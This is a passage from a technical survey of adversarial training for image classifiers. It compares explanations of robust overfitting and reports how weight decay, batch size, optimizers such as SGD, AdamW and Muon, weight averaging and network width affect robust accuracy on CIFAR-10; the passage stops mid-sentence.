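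Lee and Chung prove that, in a two-class model of a two-layer network, robust accuracy on learnable test examples approaches 100% if all the training examples are learnable. A few unlearnable training examples are enough to hold it to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The model assumes that the network cannot detect the feature that identifies the unlearnable examples, and that training attacks alter only the informative part of the input. The result shows that the mechanism is possible, but does not estimate how large the effect is in a CNN.

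*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) also attributes the fall to labels that do not match the attacked images. It describes the fall as the early part of an "epoch-wise double descent", in which test performance worsens and later improves again. If so, robust accuracy should recover if training continues for long enough. Rice and colleagues' main run was still well below its peak after 200 epochs, so any recovery would have to come later.

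*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) attributes the fall to images with a small loss under attack rather than to hard images, based on experiments that left out parts of the training data. A training method that stops the loss from getting too small eliminated the fall. The disagreement over which images are responsible may be partly about timing, because a hard image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it.

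In *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubt that overfitting is the main cause. In long runs with the single-step attack FGSM, they saw the training perturbations decay into random noise, and generating them with a more sophisticated method mostly prevented the drop in robust accuracy. This is a plausible cause in single-step training, but it does not explain why Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 7.72 points after training against ten-step PGD, the same kind of attack they used to test it.

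### Sharp minima in weight space

Robust accuracy could also fall if late training moved the weights into sharper and sharper minima of the loss on attacked images. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they barely raise it. The loss varies with the weights in a slightly different way on test images than on training images, so weights at a sharp minimum for the training images may give a much higher loss on the test images.

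Dong and colleagues compared four measures that might predict the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Two were based on the size of the weights, one on how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, and one on flatness in weight space. The networks were trained on either true or random labels, with various combinations of regularizers. Networks trained on random labels sometimes scored as simpler than the others on the first three measures, even though they had learned nothing that could carry over to new images. Flatness in weight space was more reliable. However, the study compared different networks, and showing that declining flatness causes the late fall in robust accuracy would require tracking flatness through a single run.

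If robust accuracy falls because the weights settle into a narrow minimum, the fall should begin once the learning rate is low, since large updates tend to move the weights out of such a minimum. Rice and colleagues found this timing. But memorisation would produce the same timing, because small updates also make it easier to fit individual images. The combination of distillation and weight averaging in the table above does not separate the two explanations either, because it changes both the labels and the weights.

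### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the late fall in robust accuracy to the loss of features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel in an image raises the network's scores for both classes, which early in training helps separate them from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Later, when the network already classifies most training images correctly under attack, the extra truck score on a picture of a car is one of the few remaining sources of loss. One-hot labels penalise that score, so training shifts weight from wheels to features that only cars have.

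The researchers measured this in the network's last layer, which calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of feature values. For each class, they listed each feature's average contribution to the correct class's score across attacked test images. They compared the lists for each pair of classes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. They then added up the positive similarities to get one number for the whole network, with a maximum of 90 for ten classes.

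The table gives this similarity score and the robust accuracy for networks trained at three perturbation limits:

| Training limit | Score, epoch 10 | Score, best checkpoint | Score, end | Accuracy, epoch 10 | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

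At every limit, the score rises until the best checkpoint and then drops by half or more. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is much milder than at 8/255, the best and last checkpoints did not differ significantly. The late drop at larger limits also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under an ℓ2 limit, and in a small vision transformer. Training with distillation, which largely prevents robust overfitting, produced no large drop.

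Still, shared features cannot be the whole explanation. At 8/255, the final network's similarity score is 9.0, about half its score at epoch 10, yet its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher, so whatever else it learned in between more than offset the loss of shared features. The evidence is also correlational, because none of these experiments removed or restored shared features while holding everything else fixed. Distillation comes closest, but its softer labels would also reduce memorisation.

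Comparing perturbation limits does not clearly separate the two explanations. Both imply less overfitting at 2/255 than at 8/255. Above 8/255, the fall in robust accuracy shrinks, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. A simple version of the memorisation account implies a larger fall, because one-hot labels should suit the attacked images even less at these limits. The researchers argue that networks trained at very large limits learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. But these networks also have less robust accuracy to lose, and as a proportion of the peak the three falls are nearly equal, at 10 to 12%.

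The paper supports its account with a small mathematical model. The model has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature shared with each of the other two. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the exclusive features and w₂ to the shared ones. If the perturbation limit is above a threshold, adversarial training sets w₂ to zero, while w₁ always stays positive. Yet raising w₂ from zero up to w₁ would make the classifier more likely to resist an attack on a new example. Label smoothing raises the threshold, so the classifier keeps using shared features at larger limits. These theorems describe the classifier at the end of training. They do not prove that a network first learns shared features and then discards them, which would explain why robust accuracy peaks and then falls.

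### Theorems on early stopping and interpolation

None of these explanations guarantees that an earlier checkpoint will be a good one. For some simplified networks, theorists can prove it. Most of their results use the neural tangent kernel, a description of training that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit each weight barely moves, and the network's output changes as if it were a linear function of the weights. Training with squared error in infinitely small steps then has an explicit solution. If the initial output is zero, the output at time t is

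f_t(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (I − exp(−t K(X, X)/n)) · Y

Here X and Y are the n training inputs and their target values, I is the identity matrix, and the kernel K(x, x′) measures how much training on x′ changes the output at x. The eigenvectors of K(X, X) split the targets into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. By time t, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−tλ/n) of each pattern. At t = 5, that is 99.3% of a pattern with λ/n = 1 but only 0.5% of one with λ/n = 0.001. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, and the jagged patterns needed to fit noise have small ones, so stopping early fits the broad trend and leaves out much of the noise.

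Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, turn this into a guarantee. They consider regression, where the targets are numbers: a smooth function f* plus random noise. An attack can move each test input by a distance of up to r, and the adversarial risk is the average of the largest squared error it can cause. Even the best possible method has a worst-case risk of the order of

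r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where d is the number of input dimensions and s measures the smoothness of f*. Hou and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network reaches this rate if training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), provided that s is greater than d/2.

If training continues indefinitely, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the function with the smallest kernel norm that passes through every noisy training point. The interpolant's risk grows at least in proportion to log(n·r^d), provided that n·r^d grows without bound. Up to a constant factor, n·r^d is the number of training points within the attack's reach. The same lower bound holds once the training time t exceeds n^(6/d + 1). With one input dimension, s = 1 and 1,000 training points, and ignoring constants, the good stopping time is about 100, while the lower bound applies only after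 10²¹. The theorems don't establish how the risk changes between those times, although Hou and colleagues' experiments show it falling and then rising on two synthetic datasets and one medical dataset.

Peng and Yang (2026) show in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that fitting the training data exactly can harm robustness in any regression method, not only in neural networks. A function that passes through every training point reproduces the noise in the data, so an attacker can move a test input to the noisiest training point within reach. In one simulation with 80 training points, an ordinary smooth fit had a median error of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 when the attack could move the input by 0.05. For an interpolating method designed to do well on unchanged inputs, the same attack raised the median error from 0.093 to 0.827. A function avoids this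 extra error if it misses the training points by a wide enough margin, of the order of √(log n), where n is the number of training points.

As a consequence, more training data can make an interpolating method less robust at a fixed attack radius, because more noisy points fall within that radius. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In the nearest evidence from CIFAR-10, the extra images that Rice and colleagues added instead raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. Even at the end of training, robust accuracy was about level with early stopping.

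CIFAR-10 is not a fair test of the theorem because it is far from the theorem's conditions. Peng and Yang hold the number of dimensions fixed as the data grow, and assume that inputs occur throughout the space. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so at r = 8/255, n·r^d is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. If images were spread over the whole space, an attack would almost never reach a training image other than its starting point. Real photographs are much more clustered, and neither theorem covers them.

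Both papers also study ordinary training on unchanged inputs. A network that has learned to classify attacked training images correctly cannot have a narrow spike around each one, because the training attack would have found it, so any damage from memorisation must take a different form. In the theorems, the noise is random error in the targets, whereas most CIFAR-10 labels are right, and the mismatch that Dong and colleagues describe arises only when the attack alters the image.

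*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) adds the attack to the kernel equations. It replaces the fixed perturbation limit with an attack of adjustable strength and derives almost the same solution as for ordinary training, except that each training image has its own effective training time, which advances faster when the attack on that image is stronger. These differences in speed make the network robust by changing which patterns it fits first. Given unlimited time, the network fits every pattern whatever the speeds, and reaches the same solution as ordinary training. Early stopping helps because it ends training while the differences in speed still affect what the network has fitted.

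Fu and Wang tested whether the clocks can produce robustness by tuning them directly, using 12,000 CIFAR-10 images. This raised the robust accuracy of an infinitely wide CNN with five convolutional layers from 1.65% to 23.48% at 8/255. It is unclear whether real networks lose their robustness the way the proof describes. The proof assumes squared loss and small perturbations, and it ends with a network that gains nothing from adversarial training, whereas Rice and colleagues' network still had 48.6% robust accuracy after 200 epochs. In practice, robust accuracy on the training images also climbs to nearly 100%, which would not happen if the network were turning back into an ordinary one.

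Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that adversarial training with early stopping can bring a network with one hidden layer arbitrarily close to the best possible robust accuracy. Their proof allows noisy labels, but it covers only two classes and assumes that the training attack always finds the worst change to the input. Training stops when the weights have moved a set distance from their starting values, which Li and Telgarsky note probably happens much earlier than robust overfitting. The theorem therefore shows that a good network exists early in training, but not that later ones are worse.

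## Weight decay, batch size, batch normalization, optimizer and weight averaging

Early stopping picks the highest robust accuracy that a run reaches. That peak depends on several other settings, some of which researchers record only in their code.

Pang and colleagues measured these effects on CIFAR-10 by changing one setting at a time. They started from the PGD adversarial training protocol described in the first section, which sets weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁴, trains on batches of 128 images and starts at a learning rate of 0.1.

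An effect's size can be judged against how much a successful defence gains over the baseline. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-28-10 networks with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES under the same protocol, and TRADES scored 1.11 points higher. They also repeated the PGD baseline ten times and got a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so two single runs with identical settings can easily differ by half a point. Pang and colleagues report repeat runs only for TRADES, so gaps of that size in their other results are weak evidence.

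### Weight decay

Adversarial training usually updates the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum:

v ← 0.9 · v + (gradient of the loss + c · w)

w ← w − η · v

Here w is a weight, η is the learning rate and c is the weight decay. The running total v keeps 90% of its value from one update to the next, so a constant term added at each update builds up to ten times its initial size. If the loss had no gradient, each update would shrink the weight by a fraction of about 10ηc. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight would shrink by 18% per epoch with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and by 4% with 1 × 10⁻⁴. In real training, the gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage.

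Researchers commonly use three values of weight decay. On WRN-34-10 they give very different results:

| Weight decay | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

AutoAttack accuracy rises by 5.76 points from the lowest weight decay to the highest, about five times the advantage of TRADES in Gowal and colleagues' comparison. Natural accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points, so anyone tuning weight decay on unchanged images would have no reason to prefer one value to another. Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, but only upward from 5 × 10⁻⁴ in factors of ten, so they did not see how much smaller values reduce robustness.

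Other defences also benefit from higher weight decay. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on WRN-34-10 adds two to three points for TRADES, 1.07 for a single-step method and 1.42 for "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch several times. The last two ran for only 15 and 24 epochs, which may be why they gained less.

Pang and colleagues suggest that a suitable weight decay widens the margin, the distance an image can move before the network misclassifies it. They moved images along the direction of a PGD-10 attack and along a random direction, then mapped where the prediction stayed correct. This region was larger with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Wider margins would fit the flat natural accuracy, because an unchanged image only has to be on the right side of the boundary, at any distance. But this explanation nearly restates the result, since robust accuracy already measures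 how many images have a margin too wide for the attack to cross. It also leaves open why weight decay widens the margin.

Cutting the learning rate earlier does not close the gap. Networks with a small weight decay learn faster and start to overfit sooner, so the first learning rate drop, at epoch 100, may come too late for them. Pang and colleagues retrained the two networks with smaller weight decay, cutting the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These networks matched the natural accuracy of the network trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but their robust accuracy was still lower.

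### Batch size

The number of epochs is fixed, so larger batches mean fewer updates: about 10,800 with batches of 512, instead of the usual 43,000. A common remedy is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues tested batch sizes with and without it, reporting accuracy under PGD-10 only:

| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
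|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | (same) | 56.60% | (same) |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowers WRN-34-10's robustness by 6.43 points without scaling and by 1.11 points with it. The larger drop again doesn't show up in natural accuracy, which without scaling is 86.29% at batch size 512, slightly above the default.

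Part of this loss may come from weaker effective weight decay. How much weight decay shrinks the weights over an epoch depends on the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of updates. At the usual learning rate, batches of 512 give a quarter as many updates as batches of 128, so they shrink the weights as much as batches of 128 would with a weight decay of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. Their 50.17% accuracy lies between the 49.45% and 52.08% that WRN-34-10 scored at weight decays of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. Batches of 256 correspond to a weight decay of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and their 52.90% also fits the weight decay results. Scaling the learning rate with the batch size restores the full shrinkage and most of the lost accuracy.

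This is only an inference from two tables, and it does not explain the small-batch results. With batches of 64 and a scaled learning rate, the pull is the same as in the default protocol, yet WRN-34-10 scores 1.74 points lower.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each channel inside the network to a standard mean and variance. In train mode, the network calculates the mean and variance from the current batch and adds them to a running average. In eval mode, which is used for testing, it uses the running average without updating it.

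Batch normalization can run in either train or eval mode during the extra passes that construct each attack. Rice and colleagues used train mode, while the original TRADES code uses eval mode. With a ten-step attack in train mode, ten of every eleven passes that update the running average use unfinished adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues argue that this blurs the statistics the network uses at test time.

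Across six architectures, switching to eval mode raised natural accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by −0.34 to +0.24 points, so Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode. However, it may slightly reduce robustness in wide networks. They compared the two modes in six pairs of WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 networks trained with PGD adversarial training, and eval mode had lower AutoAttack accuracy in all six, by 0.12 to 0.81 points.

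When a layer feeds directly into batch normalization, weight decay can't make it less sensitive just by shrinking its weights. Halving all the weights halves the layer's output, but batch normalization then rescales the output and undoes the change. Weight decay can still affect training, because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones.

### Label smoothing and activation functions

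Label smoothing at a strength of 0.2 lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.8 and shares the rest among the other classes. On WRN-34-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 53.00%, the best result among the four strengths Pang and colleagues tried. On ResNet-18, the best strength was 0.3, which raised accuracy from 48.51% to 49.24%. Natural accuracy hardly changed.

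A gain of 0.7 or 0.8 points is nearly as large as the advantage of TRADES, but some of it may come from weakening the attack. Smoothing changes how confident the network is, which can make its gradients less useful to gradient-based attacks. To check this, Pang and colleagues ran 1,000-step PGD with ten restarts on the ResNet-18 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, a smoothing strength of 0.3 raised accuracy from 52.31% to 53.02%. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the scores of the correct class and its closest rival, the same strength raised accuracy only from 50.55% to 50.85%, and a strength of 0.4 lowered it to slightly below 50.55%. Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing on networks trained with extra unlabelled images and saw no improvement in any setting.

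A CNN applies an activation function to each channel value between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which creates a kink there. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), has a similar shape without the kink. A smoother function might give the training attack more useful gradients. On ResNet-18, replacing ReLU with Softplus raised PGD-10 accuracy from 53.58% to 54.30% with PGD adversarial training, and raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.4 points with TRADES. On WRN-34-10 with PGD adversarial training, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.51 points but slightly lowered PGD-10 accuracy. Pang and colleagues conclude that smooth activations mainly help smaller networks.

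Several other activation functions did worse than ReLU, but the comparison is uneven because Pang and colleagues trained four of them (ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh) with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of ReLU's value, after they performed very badly at the default. Gowal and colleagues found that SiLU, which multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the input, added 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.13 with extra data. Other smooth functions showed no consistent benefit in their experiments.

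These small gains are not additive. On WRN-34-10, label smoothing of 0.1 adds 0.55 points under AutoAttack and Softplus adds 0.51, but the two together add only 0.82. Adding eval-mode batch normalization to both lowers AutoAttack accuracy to 52.21%, almost the same as the baseline.

### SGD, Adam and AdamW

Adam is a popular alternative to SGD. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. AdamW does the same but applies weight decay outside the division.

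| Optimizer | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, natural | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Adam | 83.20% | 44.04% | 81.00% | 46.52% |
| AdamW | 81.68% | 42.39% | 80.72% | 45.79% |

Pang and colleagues also tried three variants of SGD, which came within 0.6 points of the standard version. Adam and AdamW scored 4.5 to 6.4 points lower than standard SGD, a difference as large as the effect of weight decay.

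This was probably not a fair test of Adam and AdamW. The SGD settings follow Rice and colleagues' protocol, which already worked well, whereas Pang and colleagues report Adam and AdamW at a single initial learning rate, 0.0001. They also give no separate weight decay for AdamW. If they kept the default of 5 × 10⁻⁴, each update shrank each weight by only 0.0001 × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. That adds up to about 0.2% over 100 epochs, compared with 18% in a single epoch for SGD, so AdamW would have trained with effectively no weight decay. SGD lost 5.76 points when its weight decay was divided by five, so the missing weight decay could account for much of AdamW's deficit. Adam and AdamW do badly at these settings, but they might do considerably better with more tuning.

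### Muon

Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure these stretches. SGD's updates often have a few large singular values and many small ones, so they mostly change the layer in a few directions. Muon adjusts the update so that all its singular values are close to 1. It scales the momentum matrix down to X and then repeats the step

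X ← 1.5 · X − 0.5 · X Xᵀ X

which turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* compares Muon with SGD and AdamW over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint for networks trained and tested with Auto-PGD at 8/255. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18, and the two ViT networks are vision transformers, not CNNs.

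| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% | 39.64% | 43.86% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.11% | 42.47% | 46.71% |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.12% | 42.59% | 46.58% |
| ViT-B | 30.97% | 12.12% | 30.36% |
| ViT-L | 34.26% | 12.85% | 31.79% |

Muon scores 2.60 points higher than SGD on WRN-34-10 and 5.46 points higher on WRN-34-20, but lower than SGD on the other three networks. It takes about 1% more training time.

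Muon's lead over SGD on the wide networks probably reflects a weak SGD baseline. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with SGD, scored 52.19% under AutoAttack, more than eight points above the SGD network here and more than five above the Muon network, even though AutoAttack is a stronger test. SGD also gets worse in this study as the networks get larger, whereas it gets better in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The learning rate may be the cause. The study gives an initial rate of 1.0 for all convolutional networks, ten times the usual value for SGD, and Rice and colleagues lost more than four points on ResNet-18 when they raised the rate to only 0.5. The study also mentions no separate rate for AdamW on these networks, so its results don't show whether AdamW can do well with proper tuning.

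Another table in the study lists AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10, but all three are identical to the Auto-PGD results above. AutoAttack normally gives lower results than Auto-PGD alone, so the table adds no independent support for Muon's lead.

The researchers also prove that Muon limits how large a layer's largest singular value can become. At their settings the limit is about 2,200, while the largest singular values they measured in trained networks were between 1 and 55. The limit is too far above these values to explain differences in robustness, and SGD often produced smaller values than Muon.

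SGD performed best on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained against two kinds of perturbation reached 22.22% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack with SGD, 19.04% with Muon and 7.62% with AdamW, measured on 2,000 validation images. The researchers used a much lower learning rate for Muon and AdamW in this experiment and suggest that Muon needs more tuning at this scale.

They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training towards flat minima by calculating each update from the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. On WRN-34-10, SAM's robust accuracy was 46.08% at the best checkpoint and 46.20% at the end of training, while SGD's fell from 44.11% to 37.23%. This fits the idea that sharp minima contribute to robust overfitting, although SGD's accuracy might have fallen less with better tuning. SAM is slower because it calculates two gradients per update.

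### Weight averaging

Weight averaging leaves the training itself unchanged. Alongside the current weights θ, the computer keeps a second set, θ′, and nudges it towards θ after every update:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Researchers then test θ′ instead of θ. The decay rate τ sets how many recent updates the average covers. At τ = 0.9995, each update moves θ′ 0.05% of the way towards the latest weights, so the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or five epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

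Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.73 points with extra unlabelled images. The gain on CIFAR-10 alone is slightly larger than the 1.11 points from TRADES, and weight averaging requires no change to the loss or the attack. They chose checkpoints on validation images and tested with a strong set of attacks, so neither the choice of checkpoint nor a weak attack is likely to explain the gain.

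They offer two reasons why averaging helps: it finds flatter minima than SGD alone, and the averaged network behaves somewhat like an ensemble of networks from different points in the run. Averaging also makes the exact stopping point less important. Without it, robust accuracy peaks briefly after the second learning-rate cut and then declines, so a researcher who checks only every few epochs could easily miss the peak. The averaged network stays near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the same checks would probably catch it.

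*FastAT Benchmark* reports a much larger gain. Its ResNet-18 networks trained for 100 epochs with PGD adversarial training, and the figures below are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Natural, without averaging | Natural, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 82.36% | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 57.62% | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.37% | 48.07% | 17.04% | 19.77% |

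The Tiny ImageNet networks were PreActResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, averaging raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.16 points and lowers natural accuracy by 2.99 points, with about 1% more training time. The AutoAttack gain is too large to be due to chance, because the standard deviations across runs are below 0.2 points for both AutoAttack figures.

Averaging may not account for the whole gain. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 48.51% without averaging, more than four points above the unaveraged network here. One difference is that the benchmark uses a smooth one-cycle learning-rate schedule. Rice and colleagues found that smooth schedules reach lower peak robustness than a sudden drop in the learning rate. Averaging, like a sudden drop, cancels much of the back-and-forth movement of the weights, so it may be making up for the schedule. Label smoothing could be another difference. According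 to the benchmark's description, every method uses both averaging and label smoothing at a strength of 0.4, but the plain PGD network clearly lacks the averaging and may also lack the smoothing. In Pang and colleagues' tests, smoothing of that strength added only 0.32 points on ResNet-18, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

On CIFAR-10, weight averaging therefore improves a well-tuned baseline by about 1.5 points and a weaker one by about six. Even the smaller gain is enough to reverse a typical ranking of two defences if only one of them uses averaging.

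### The learning rate in ordinary networks

All the results so far concern adversarially trained networks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained networks only on unchanged images and tested whether the usual training settings affect robustness. They used two attacks that do not require access to the network's weights. Each was run on 1,000 test images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In the transfer attack, the attacker trains ten substitute networks, constructs adversarial examples against them, and tries those examples on the target. In the query attack, the attacker submits up to 500 altered versions of an image to the target and uses its output probabilities to search for one it misclassifies.

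For a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the learning rate moved the two kinds of robustness in opposite directions:

| Learning rate | Natural accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Both trends also appeared on ImageNet, with a smaller effect on the transfer attack and a larger effect on the query attack. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered accuracy under the transfer attack from 20% to 11% and raised it under the query attack from 12% to 34%.

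Zimmer and Karame attribute both trends to smoothness. A high learning rate leads to flatter minima, where networks tend to respond more smoothly to changes in the image. Query attacks on a smooth network are harder because they have to change the image more to alter the prediction. But the substitute networks are smooth too, so their loss gradients point in similar directions to the target's, and an attack on one tends to work on the other. When the target was trained at a low learning rate, its gradients had almost no similarity to those of a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1.

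The protection against transfer attacks may depend on the attacker not knowing how the target was trained. The substitutes all used default settings, and an attacker who trained them at the target's lower learning rate might do better. The query results are also noisy, since the single network's accuracy under the query attack with default settings varies between 26% and 34% across the four experiments that include those settings. The change from 13% to 26% with learning rate is larger than that spread, but the fall from 34% to 28% with larger batches is not.

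Even the best settings gave much less robustness than adversarial training. After a search over 100 combinations, a single ordinary network reached 51% robust accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack, while an adversarially trained network reached 69% and 68% with almost the same natural accuracy. Attackers with access to the weights would reduce an ordinary network's accuracy much further. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, a PreActResNet-18 trained on unchanged images had 2.34% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD.

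Zimmer and Karame also cite earlier work that links the product of the learning rate and weight decay to smoother responses to the input. This link could help explain why a larger weight decay widened the margins of Pang and colleagues' networks. But Zimmer and Karame did not vary the settings of adversarially trained networks, so the opposite effects of the learning rate may not apply to those networks.

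## What happens when every layer gets more filters

Widening every layer usually raises robust accuracy, but the gain depends on λ and weight decay. For some values of the two, a wider network has slightly lower robust accuracy than a narrower one.

### The first width experiments

The belief that robust networks need to be wide goes back to Mądry and colleagues. They began with a small network for MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units, each connected to every output of the previous layer. They then doubled all three numbers repeatedly, ending at 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

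PGD adversarial training failed on the smallest networks, which assigned every image to the same class. Networks of that size could learn to classify digits when trained on unchanged images, so they were too small only for adversarial training. A network with the largest layer sizes reached 98.8% natural accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a network with 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages with a version ten times as wide. The wide version has the same filter counts as WRN-34-10. They trained each network in three ways and tested it with PGD at 8/255:

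| Training images | Natural, narrow | Natural, wide | PGD, narrow | PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 87.4% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Without PGD training, width gave almost no protection. With PGD training, the wide network's natural accuracy was 7.9 points higher than the narrow network's, but its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. That gain in robust accuracy came only from classifying more images correctly before the attack. Under attack, the narrow network kept 55% of its correct classifications and the wide network kept 52%.

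The loss on attacked training images fell much further, from 1.11 in the narrow network to 0.0218 in the wide one. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 33% and 98% for the correct class, so the wide network fitted those images almost perfectly. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, which gave the wide network plenty of time to overfit. The narrow network probably overfitted far less, since its training loss was much higher. Comparing each network's best checkpoint might therefore have shown a larger benefit from width.

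Mądry and colleagues explain the need for width geometrically. A simple boundary between classes may be enough to separate the images, but a robust boundary must also keep every permitted alteration of each image on the correct side, so it has to be more complicated.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disagrees with an early paper by Mądry and colleagues. It objects that their networks did not use all the capacity they already had, and argues that surplus capacity makes a network less robust. However, a network may need extra filters to learn a robust solution even if it barely uses them after training. The failure of the smallest MNIST networks is consistent with this.

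*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that extra filters helped against attacks transferred from other networks but made networks more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. It concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. That conclusion does not hold for the TRADES networks that Wu and colleagues trained at λ = 6, whose accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose with width, from 44.95% for WRN-34-1 to 54.02% for WRN-34-10.

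### Width and robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues ran a finer sweep. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same protocol at every width, up to the largest network their hardware could run. The two widest networks for which they give figures are:

| Network | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
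| WRN-28-20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width raised robustness by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 points at the final one, but required about four times as many weights. Robust overfitting left a large gap between the two checkpoints at every width.

At the end of training, the sweep also showed "double descent", in which test error falls, rises, then falls again as networks get wider. In ordinary training, the rise usually comes near the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. In Rice and colleagues' sweep, the second fall began at a widening factor of about 5, where networks were still far from fitting all the attacked training images.

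Every network got worse late in training, but beyond a factor of 5, wider networks finished with higher robust accuracy. This suggests that robust overfitting isn't caused only by a network's ability to fit its training data. More training and more filters both make fitting easier, so if that were the only cause, the widest networks should have finished with the lowest robust accuracy.

### Correct images and stable images

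Neither sweep shows how width changes a network's behaviour under attack. Wu and colleagues compared natural accuracy and perturbation stability at each width. Robust images are the overlap between the correct images and the stable ones, so

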